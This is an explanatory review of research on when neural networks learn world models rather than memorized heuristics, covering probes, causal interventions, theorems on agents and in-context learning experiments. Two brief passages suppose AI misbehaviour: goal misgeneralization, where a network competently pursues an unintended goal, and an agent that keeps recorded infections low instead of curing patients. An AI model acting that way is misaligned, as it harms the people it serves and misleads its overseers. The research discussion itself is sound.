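# Which training pressures lead neural networks to learn world models instead of memorized heuristics

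## World models, lookup-like heuristics and how to tell them apart

An artificial neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure changes step by step until the network produces good outputs on a large set of examples. Networks can produce the same good outputs in different ways. A network that gives driving directions might hold something like a street map and work out each route from it, or it might store many responses of the form "at this crossing, with that destination, turn left". The map-like solution is a world model, an internal representation of the state of an environment and of how states follow from one another, which the network uses to produce its outputs. The stored responses are lookup-like heuristics, rules that map features of familiar situations directly to responses and that fail when those features no longer predict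 the right response.

The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. The term is now used more loosely, and *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) distinguishes a narrow definition, a system that predicts what would follow from each possible action, from a broad one that includes any system that generates future states, such as a video generator. Many such systems are designed as world models. It is harder to establish whether a network trained for some other purpose has learned one.

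The distinction between world models and heuristics matters for goals because a network with a usable world model can competently pursue an objective in situations that no stored response covers, and its behavior there depends on which objective it acquired in training. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates the world model, which describes the world, from the planner, which chooses actions to meet an objective. If the world model is accurate but the objective is wrong, the result can be goal misgeneralization, in which the network competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

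### A table of moves and a map of streets

A map of Manhattan's streets needs far fewer entries than a table of next moves. Researchers have trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes through these streets, and *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) extracted representations of 4,516 crossings from one of them. A table that stores the next move for every ordered pair of current position and destination would need 4,516 × 4,516 entries, or about 20.4 million. A map needs only the streets that leave each crossing. The street graph built for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 4,580 crossings and 9,846 streets, slightly more than two exits per crossing. At that rate, a map of 4,516 crossings would need about 9,700 entries, roughly 2,100 times fewer than the table.

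Using the map takes more computation than using the table, because the system has to search the map for a route, while the table gives the next move in one step. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in general terms: a predictive model can answer almost any query about the future given enough computing time, whereas cached answers are fast but cover only the queries they were stored for.

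If the street from crossing A to crossing B closes, the map loses one entry, and the next search goes around the gap. In the table, every entry that sends a taxi from A toward B becomes wrong. If A has two exits that divide the destinations evenly, about 2,260 entries are wrong, and nothing in the table links them to one another or to the street. Correcting the entries at A may not be enough, because the taxi then leaves by the other exit and reaches crossing C, where the old entry for its destination may send it straight back to A. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a local change in the environment usually changes a model locally but changes cached values over a wide area, because each value sums up a long stretch of the future.

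A complete table can handle some disturbances. If someone forces the taxi into a wrong turn, the table has an entry for its new position. Real stored responses are weaker because training supplies only some of the pairs, and pure storage leaves the rest blank. Forced turns and closed streets are therefore different tests. Vafa and colleagues used forced turns, which Quanta Magazine loosely describes as blocked streets.

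### Solutions between the two

Table and map are the ends of a range. One well-studied midpoint is the successor representation. For each pair of crossings s and s′ it stores how often a taxi that starts at s and keeps to its present way of driving will visit s′, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) | s₀ = s ],

where γ is a number below 1 and the term 1(…) equals 1 when the taxi is at s′ and 0 otherwise. To value a position, the system multiplies each stored number by the reward at the corresponding crossing and adds up the products. If the reward moves to another crossing, the same stored numbers give the new values at once. If a street closes, they are out of date, since the representation has discarded the individual steps from one crossing to the next. It has some of the flexibility of a map and lacks the part that a closure calls for.

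*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a scale by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that orders models by the questions they can help answer. A lookup table covers a fixed list of questions. A chart of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also gives their relative positions on a later date. A simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier.

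Heuristics also vary in how widely they apply. For comparisons of quantities, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines a heuristic as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. For example, choosing the quantity with the larger number gives the right answer when comparing 5 km with 3 km, but the wrong one when comparing 5 m with 3 km. A network can add up very many such cues, a "bag of heuristics", and nearly always be right within its domain. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) gives an example from a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, where the activity of one unit matches the rule that square B4 is empty if the move B4 does not appear before A4 in the input.

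The same Othello network also has an internal representation of the whole board. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) take this as a sign that many networks may combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. The useful question for any given network is therefore how much of its behavior each accounts for, and on which inputs.

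### Relational, compositional and causal structure

World models also differ in what they capture. They can capture relational structure, which is how the parts of a world connect, such as which street joins which crossings.

Compositional structure concerns how known parts combine. Vafa and colleagues kept every origin–destination pair in their test set out of the training set. A network might have seen rides that start at Wall Street and rides that end in Harlem, but none from Wall Street to Harlem. Handling that ride correctly is an example of compositional generalization, which means correctly handling new combinations of parts that each occurred in training.

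Causal structure concerns what would happen if something were changed. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and tended to label a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. In that collection, photographs with rulers showed malignant lesions more often, so relying on the ruler improved the network's score. But adding a ruler does not make a lesion malignant, so a network that represented the causes of malignancy would give the same diagnosis with or without one.

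### Training objectives and training pressure

Much of the evidence on world models comes from networks trained in one of two ways. The first is next-token prediction, where the data are sequences of tokens, such as pieces of words, moves in a game or turns in a taxi ride. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

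In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward signals in its environment instead of from explicit demonstrations (Jensen, 2023, *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*). At each step, the agent picks an action using its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, then receives a reward and enters a new state. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total discounted reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight.

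Neither the prediction loss nor the reward depends on whether the network uses a map or a table, as long as the outputs are the same. Which one it learns depends on training pressure, meaning anything in the data, objective, architecture or optimization that makes one solution easier or faster to reach than another. Storing the moves takes little capacity if the rides in the data cover a few hundred pairs of position and destination, but if they cover millions, a map with a search procedure may reach the same loss with less capacity.

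Limited size does not necessarily force a network to learn a world model instead of a lookup table. With eight possible directions, a move takes three bits, so the full Manhattan table takes about 61 million bits. The smaller of the two network sizes that Vafa and colleagues trained has 89.3 million parameters, so it seems able to store the table in principle, though training may never produce it. Mitchell guesses that limits on memory, speed and energy push humans toward abstract models, and suggests that machines may need similar constraints.

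Next-token prediction can put very little pressure on a network to represent a hidden variable, even when the input contains enough information to infer it. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) studied a simulated environment in which a hidden coefficient governs how strongly each observation depends on the one before. No single observation reveals the coefficient, so a network has to accumulate a statistic over the sequence. Doing so lowers the next-token loss by only about 0.3%, and in a network trained on next-token prediction alone, the coefficient was not readable from any of the internal states that Vakalis checked. It became readable when Vakalis added an output trained to predict it, keeping the same model family, data and number of training steps. This was an exploratory analysis of a single environment, but it rules out missing information in the input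 and an inadequate architecture as explanations for the first network's failure to represent the coefficient.

### A formal definition

Li and colleagues set out to make "this network has a world model" a claim that experimenters can check. Their core requirement is that the network's computation passes through a representation of the process that generated its data. Write w for a state of the world, α(w) for the input that the network receives about it, and f for the network. Cut the network at some intermediate layer, so that f₁ is the computation up to the cut and f₂ the rest. The activations at the cut contain a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

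g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here φ is a simplified description of the world, and g computes that description from the network's activations. For a taxi ride, α(w) is the origin, the destination and the turns so far, φ(w) is the taxi's current intersection, and g recovers that intersection from the activations. Experimenters must decide in advance what counts as simple, for instance by requiring g to be linear and φ to be easy for a person to understand. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because they could call the output of any function of the activations a world model.

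Three further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function computes it directly from the input. On a perfectly regular street grid, the starting point plus a count of moves north, south, east and west already gives the position, so finding the position in the activations would reveal nothing about the network. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function recovers it from the output. This excludes a network whose task is to name its current crossing, since it has to represent that crossing. A world model is "causal" only if it determines some aspect of what the network does. The definition also allows a "local" world model, which holds for only some inputs. Li and colleagues speculate that this may be the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

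Under this definition, a program can perform perfectly without having a world model. For example, it could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but it would be unhelpful to say it has a model of the game. The definition requires only a representation of the current state, with the effects of actions left for later work. A taxi network could therefore meet every condition by tracking its position without representing any streets, so meeting these criteria does not show that a network has a map. Real networks also satisfy the equation only approximately, and an approximate fit is evidence for a world model that explains part of the behavior.

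### Four tests and their weaknesses

**Accuracy out of distribution.** The simplest test is to score the network on situations that differ in kind from those in training. Scores on familiar situations can be badly misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Unfamiliar situations are better for telling world models from heuristics, but a failure on them does not show what went wrong. Beckmann and colleagues studied a taxi-route network whose errors had looked like proof of an incoherent street map, and showed that the network contains a faithful map and uses it. Success is not conclusive either, because a heuristic may also work under the particular changes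 the experimenters chose to test.

A **probe** is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations at one layer, W and b are the probe's parameters, and g converts the result into a prediction. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the information is present in the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns, however, that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing structure that was already there. But a linear probe may miss information stored in a nonlinear form. Running a probe on an untrained network provides a control. In Beckmann and colleagues' network, a linear probe for latitude explained 98.8% of the variance across held-out crossings, compared with 53.4%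 in a randomly initialized copy.

Even a sound probe result doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which researchers removed the information a probe had identified, measured the network's behavior, and found that the probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is for the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image networks that count objects. Probes accurately read the count from some final-layer activity that no longer affected the answer, but recovered little from some middle-layer activity that could flip the answer.

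**Causal interventions.** Researchers can test whether a network uses the information it represents by editing its internal activity and watching the output. Li and colleagues describe a network trained on product reviews in which one unit tracked whether the review was favorable. The network wrote negative continuations when researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

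An edit can also put the network into a state that never arises naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across a wide range of methods, and that some experiments multiply activations by as much as 15. The resulting states are sometimes harmless and sometimes misrepresent the network's normal mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews two other hazards. An edit may succeed through a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use, though researchers dispute how often this happens. And if experimenters allow a flexible enough translation between a network's activity and a proposed algorithm, they can match any network to any algorithm. Li and colleagues insist on simple functions, which guards against the same problem.

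**Transfer to new tasks.** A network that represents the structure of its world should learn a second task in that world faster, or from fewer examples, than one that stored answers to the first task. But training on the second task changes the network. Vakalis notes that readouts that adapt in this way can alter the representation they are meant to measure, and therefore relies on frozen networks. The result also depends on how the tasks differ. A successor representation of Manhattan would transfer well to a new destination but badly to a new street plan, so an experimenter who varied only the destinations could easily mistake it for a map.

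## Theorems about which agents must contain a world model

Probes, causal interventions and transfer tests each examine one trained network. Some theorems instead apply to any agent that performs well over a wide range of situations, and show what information it must contain, whatever its architecture or training. The best-known early attempt at such a result is the good regulator theorem of 1970. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that it proves only that some optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. This is much weaker than the claim people often cite the theorem for, that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it.

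The newer results measure performance by regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the agent's own. If U is the utility of the outcome, π the agent's policy and π* the best possible policy, the regret is

δ = E^{π*}[U] − E^{π}[U].

An optimal agent has zero regret. In the theorems, regret only describes how competent the agent already is, but it can also be a training target. Minimax regret training, for example, seeks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a set of environments.

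### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They define a causal model as a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A distribution shift is either an intervention that changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing its value or swapping yes and no, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no practice in the changed environment.

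The theorem assumes that the agent makes a single decision, which does not alter the variables that determine its utility. This covers labelling a photograph but not driving a taxi. The best policy must also depend on the distribution of the environment's variables, since otherwise one fixed response would be optimal under every shift. The variables must take finitely many values and include every common cause, and whoever reconstructs the model must know the utility function. Under these conditions, in almost all environments, the optimal policies for all the shifts determine the whole graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters, as when one variable affects only the spread of another and never the expected utility.

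The proof works by finding the mixtures of shifts at which the best decision switches. Suppose a doctor has to label patients as high-risk or low-risk without being able to test for an infection. Compared with the low-risk label, the high-risk label gains 3 units of utility if the patient is infected and loses 1 if not. Let q be the unknown probability of infection after vaccination. Now consider a shift in which the hospital vaccinates each patient with probability p and otherwise clears any infection. The expected gain from the high-risk label is

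p(3q − (1 − q)) − (1 − p) = 4pq − 1.

As p rises from zero, an optimal doctor switches to the high-risk label at p = 1/(4q), so a switch at p = 0.5 means that q = 0.5. Suppose the hospital then withholds the vaccine instead of giving it, and the same procedure produces a switch at p = 0.3125. The infection probability without vaccination is then 0.8, so vaccination lowers it, and the graph must include an arrow from vaccination to infection. The doctor's labels therefore reveal a causal relation between two variables that the doctor never observes.

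An imperfect agent makes the switch slightly too early or too late. Richens and Everitt show that the resulting error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and that weak causal links may become impossible to detect. They also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under such shifts.

The assumption about shifts is very demanding, since the agent must handle every mixture of such interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal structure. They also expect the theorem to extend to tasks in which actions change the environment, though their proof does not cover such tasks.

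The theorem also implies that no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts if the training data and the learner's assumptions together don't determine the causal structure. For example, labelled photographs can show that rulers and malignant lesions occur together, but they generally can't show what would happen if someone added a ruler. Richens and Everitt state explicitly that the incentive to learn a causal model does not make a simple reward signal sufficient for learning one.

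### Pursuing goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. The agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an approximation of the transition probabilities.

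The simplest goals are to reach a particular state or take a particular action now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of these subgoals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent receives the goal as an input. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. This is a relative form of regret, so an agent with δ = 0.9 succeeds at least a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

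Let P be the true probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ at the next step. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can compute an estimate P̂ of this probability that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The observer obtains the estimate by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.3 on each push. Its goal is either to press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press a red button and then have it open more than k times. The buttons only commit the robot to one alternative. With k = 2, red is the better choice, since the door opens more than twice with probability 0.62. With k = 3, green is better, with a success probability of 0.65. An optimal robot therefore switches from red to green at k = 3, and the observer estimates P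 as 3/10.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse button if that button has at least half the success probability of the better one. It could then switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, which gives estimates between 0.2 and 0.4. In general, the number of openings in N pushes has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1 − P)). By a standard inequality from probability theory, the switch lies within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the mean. Dividing this distance by N bounds the error in the estimate. Each push takes two subgoals and the button takes one, so n = 2N + 1. Substituting this gives the bound above.

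| Transition probability P | Goal depth n | Number of trials | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 50 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 500 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 50 | 0 | 0.014 |

Deeper goals can make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one reveals as much about its environment as an optimal agent if its goals are ten times as deep. But for a rare transition with probability 0.01, the possible error at depth 101 is larger than the probability itself, so even an optimal agent need not distinguish that transition from an impossible one.

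If nothing in the environment is random, every P is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. On a street grid where each turn always has the same result, an agent with any failure rate below 100% on goals of depth three must have every street right, because one of the two alternatives it chooses between is impossible. But a request to eventually reach a destination has a depth of only one, and at that depth the bound places no limit on the error. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a taxi network that only ever receives destinations needs a map.

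Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned a model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement and planned with it, while the procedure had access only to their choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Raising the depth to 600 lowered these figures only to 0.155 and 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant that the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Because these agents had world models by design, the experiment supports the extraction procedure but is not evidence that agents built without a world model acquire one.

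Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to adapt to new goals. Suppose the state includes both a room's temperature and a thermometer reading. An agent that knows how the two change together can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. But if someone heats the thermometer by hand, the agent needs to know the direction of causation.

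### Agents concerned only with the next step

A companion theorem covers agents whose goals all concern the state immediately after their next action. Even an optimal agent of this kind need not know the transition probabilities, and its policy can't be used to narrow down any of them. To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider environments where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of a transition probability between 0 and 1.

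Such an agent may still need to know which action is best. If it has to turn on a light with one of two switches, it needs to know which switch is more reliable, but not whether they work 90% and 60% of the time or 30% and 20%. An agent needs the actual probabilities when its goals combine several steps and it has to weigh one long course of action against another.

### Random choices and hidden states

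The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never randomizes and sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. For agents that randomize, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that chooses by tossing a coin always does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices carry no information about the environment. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, are enough for agents that don't randomize. With these goals, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n instead of 1/√n.

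The extension to hidden states exposes a weakness in the original argument. Cifuentes found that after the first action, an agent can achieve the proof's goals with the highest possible probability by moving at random. Given unlimited time, random movement eventually brings it back to the right state as often as necessary. The only choice that requires knowledge is which button to press, which amounts to answering a question about P. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized. The goals also refer to true states that the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities.

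*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets on future observations instead of goals about hidden states. Each bet is on whether a certain observation will follow a specified sequence of actions. The agent may randomize, and it needs low regret only on average over the bets, whereas earlier theorems required competence on every goal. If the observation has a probability of 0.75, an agent that always bets against it wins 25% of the time when it could have won 75%, a relative regret of two thirds. An agent with an average relative regret of 1% on bets where one outcome has a probability of at least 0.75 can therefore choose the less likely outcome at most 1.5% of the time.

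Nayebi derives a requirement for memory from this result. For example, two corridors might look identical, but walking forward leads to a door with probability 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the routes it took to them must bet the same way in both, so its average regret over the two is at least one third. To get below that, the agent's memory must distinguish the routes.

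Correct bets show only which outcome is more likely. An agent that bets on an event could assign it a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that even perfect betting does not in general determine which. To recover the probabilities, an observer has to offer the agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with a range of known odds. Even perfect knowledge of each action's effects does not answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

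Average regret is a far more realistic assumption than competence on every goal, but the bets are predictions, so the assumption is already close to the conclusion. Nayebi acknowledges that what an agent must know depends on its tasks, and that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test. This suggests that the variety of training tasks matters more than their number, since even a million tasks that depend on the same distinction don't require the agent to learn another.

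### The information in one optimal policy

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, 2026) object that the goals in the 2025 theorem feel unnatural, and that success on them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. They consider an agent that maximizes a single reward, the standard setup in reinforcement learning, and ask how much its policy reveals about the environment. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state, and that the policy is optimal, has no memory and picks one fixed action in each state.

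There are mⁿ such policies for n states (n no longer stands for goal depth) and m actions. Before seeing the policy, the observer considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Ties between policies have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

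For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The transition probabilities of such an environment have 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free values, so one optimal policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each. This is far too little information for a world model that could predict the results of arbitrary actions. A lookup table that stores one of m actions for each of n states also takes exactly n log₂ m bits. The result therefore shows a precise sense in which every optimal policy reflects its environment, but it gives no reason to expect a world model instead of a lookup table. It also covers only optimal policies, and Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal ones to future work.

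### Information without a usable model

Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to generalize to long-horizon tasks must have learned a world model. This does not show that a given training method will produce such an agent, and it is compatible with methods that do not explicitly train a world model.

The theorem also does not show that the agent stores its knowledge in a form it can use for anything else. Richens and colleagues state that they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table can meet the conditions of the proof. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 trials for each, the procedure needs about 100,000 either-or goals. An agent could store the correct first action for each goal and then move at random, which Cifuentes showed to be optimal. An observer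 could extract every transition probability from the agent's choices to within 0.07, yet the agent could not plan a route. Li and colleagues' definition requires that a world model be recoverable from the network's activations by a simple function, which the theorem does not guarantee.

Storing every response becomes impossible if the agent has to handle a much wider range of goals. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth n. Even with only two alternatives per goal, it grows like 2^(2n|S||A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the same small environment at depth 101, the exponent is 20,200. No physical system could store that many responses, so an agent competent at all of these goals would have to compute its responses from something more compact. This argument from storage capacity is separate from the theorems,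 and it favors a usable model only when the agent's competence extends far beyond the goals that the proofs require.

The theorems also take the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure infers a world model from a policy and a goal, so it can go wrong if the agent pursues something other than the stated goal. If the robot in the door example had come to prefer green buttons, it would press green at every threshold, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the door never opens.

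Finding an accurate world model in an agent would not reveal the agent's goal. Richens and Everitt proved that a complete causal model of an environment is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over the environment's variables. An agent could use the same model of a hospital to cure as many patients as possible or merely to keep the recorded number of infections low.

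## Small networks: when a general rule displaces memorized answers

The theorems describe agents that already perform well across many situations, but they don't show which solution a given training run will produce. To study that question, researchers train small networks on artificial tasks for which they can write both a general rule and a memorized alternative as exact formulas. They vary the data, the network and the length of training, and measure which formula the network's outputs match.

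### Two ways to solve a regression task

Much of this work concerns in-context learning, the ability of a trained network to pick up a task from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied it in transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The input contains up to 16 examples, each a random vector x with a target y = w·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.25, and the network has to predict the target of the next x. They drew M task vectors before training and trained the network only on those tasks, always with fresh examples. They then tested it on the same M tasks and on newly drawn ones.

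The best possible predictor for the M training tasks is a weighted average of the stored task vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σₜ (yₜ − wᵢ·xₜ)² / 2σ² ).

The weights pᵢ add up to 1, and a stored task gets more weight the better it fits the examples in the input. The prediction for the next x is ŵ·x. For tasks drawn from the full range of possible vectors, the best predictor is ridge regression, which uses no stored tasks:

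ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X contains the example inputs, y contains their targets and I is the identity matrix.

A version with one number per task shows why the stored-task predictor does better than ridge regression on training tasks but worse on new ones. Suppose the stored tasks are the slopes 1 and −1, the new task has slope 2, and the input contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). Slope 1 fits the examples much better than slope −1, so the stored-task predictor gives it nearly all the weight and predicts 3 for x = 3. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 10/5.25, or about 1.90, and predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6. If the true slope were 1, with examples (1, 1) and (2, 2), the stored-task predictor would be exactly right and ridge regression would predict 2.86 instead of 3.

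The stored-task predictor memorizes the training tasks rather than individual examples, so it handles new inputs as long as the task is familiar. This makes it more flexible than a table of taxi moves.

### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks matched the stored-task predictor, performing almost optimally on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their outputs moved toward ridge regression. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of training sequences per task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. With 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks or fewer, the extra data generally made the network more like the stored-task predictor, but with 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it made the network more like ridge regression. The task-diversity threshold lies between these values.

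Beyond the threshold, the networks solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, even though the stored-task predictor would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise storage of the tasks could explain this, since it would blur them into something more general. They compared the networks with a predictor that replaces each stored vector with a cloud of nearby vectors, using the cloud width that works best on new tasks. The networks still did better on new tasks than this predictor.

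The threshold rises roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. This is much slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible vectors, which is exponential in the dimension. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar linear relation for a simplified transformer whose behavior can be calculated. In the limit of many dimensions, long inputs and ample data, the gap between the model's errors on new and familiar tasks shrinks steadily as M grows and vanishes once M equals the number of dimensions.

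That threshold is far lower than the one in the experiments, where 8 dimensions required more than 16,000 tasks. One likely reason is that the simplified network cannot represent the stored-task predictor exactly, so it gains less from memorizing. The linear relation may hold for many networks, but the number of tasks required evidently depends on what each network can store.

Training loss does not show which side of the threshold a network is on. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss falls steadily regardless of the number of training tasks, but loss on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls if there are many.

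More training tasks do not always help either, because the tasks must together reveal the structure of the test tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the calculation by Lu and colleagues to training tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. They found that adding training tasks could increase the error when the test tasks varied mainly in directions where the training tasks hardly varied. By contrast, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that training on tasks from several low-dimensional subspaces can let a network handle tasks from regions that the training distribution never samples.

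### Capacity, speed or complexity

Limited capacity may explain the threshold in a smaller network, but it does not seem to explain it in a larger one. A network that cannot store M tasks has to find a more compact solution. Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller network, with 4 layers instead of 8, and its threshold was only between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this network deeper or wider raised the threshold, which fits the capacity explanation. But making the larger network wider had no effect, which suggests that something other than capacity set its threshold.

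Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, proposed that learning speed determines when a network switches from memorizing to generalizing. They generated a set of random items and randomly assigned each item one of two labels. Each input shows 100 items with their labels, then repeats one of the items without its label, and the network has to supply the missing label. It can memorize the labels of the whole set, or it can learn to find the matching item in the input and copy its label. Only copying works for new items. The switch from memorizing to copying came at a set size of about 10,000 items, although the memorizing part of the network could learn all the labels even in a set of 50,000.

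Nguyen and Reddy explain the switch as a race between two nearly independent parts of the network. Let β be the strength with which the network attends to the matching item, and w the influence of that item's label on the answer. Early in training, β grows at the rate

dβ/dt = (c/L) · w · e^β,

where L is the number of labelled items in the input and c is the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label. At first c is about one half. It falls as the network memorizes, which slows the growth of β. If the network finishes memorizing first, no error remains to drive the growth, and the copying mechanism never forms.

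Without memorization, the time to learn copying is proportional to the input length L and does not depend on M. In separate experiments, the time to memorize M labels grew roughly as M^0.7, which Nguyen and Reddy call a memorization scaling law. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold proportional to L^(1/0.7), or L^1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. Doubling the input length should raise the threshold about 2.7-fold. This result strongly supports the speed account in this task, because a pure capacity limit gives no reason to expect that exponent.

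The theory also explains why networks trained on the same data can end up with different solutions. The time a network takes to learn copying depends exponentially on the initial value of β, which is random. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items, close to the threshold. Most either learned to copy fairly early or never did, and few learned late.

An accidental feature of the data also helped networks learn copying. The correct label is one of the labels in the input, so the label that appears more often there is slightly more likely to be correct. This weak cue initially moves w in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy removed this cue by showing exactly 50 items with each label, many more networks failed to learn copying.

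A third account, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describes training as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat a network's output as a mixture of the stored-task predictor and the general predictor. The logarithm of the odds in favor of stored tasks is

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC,

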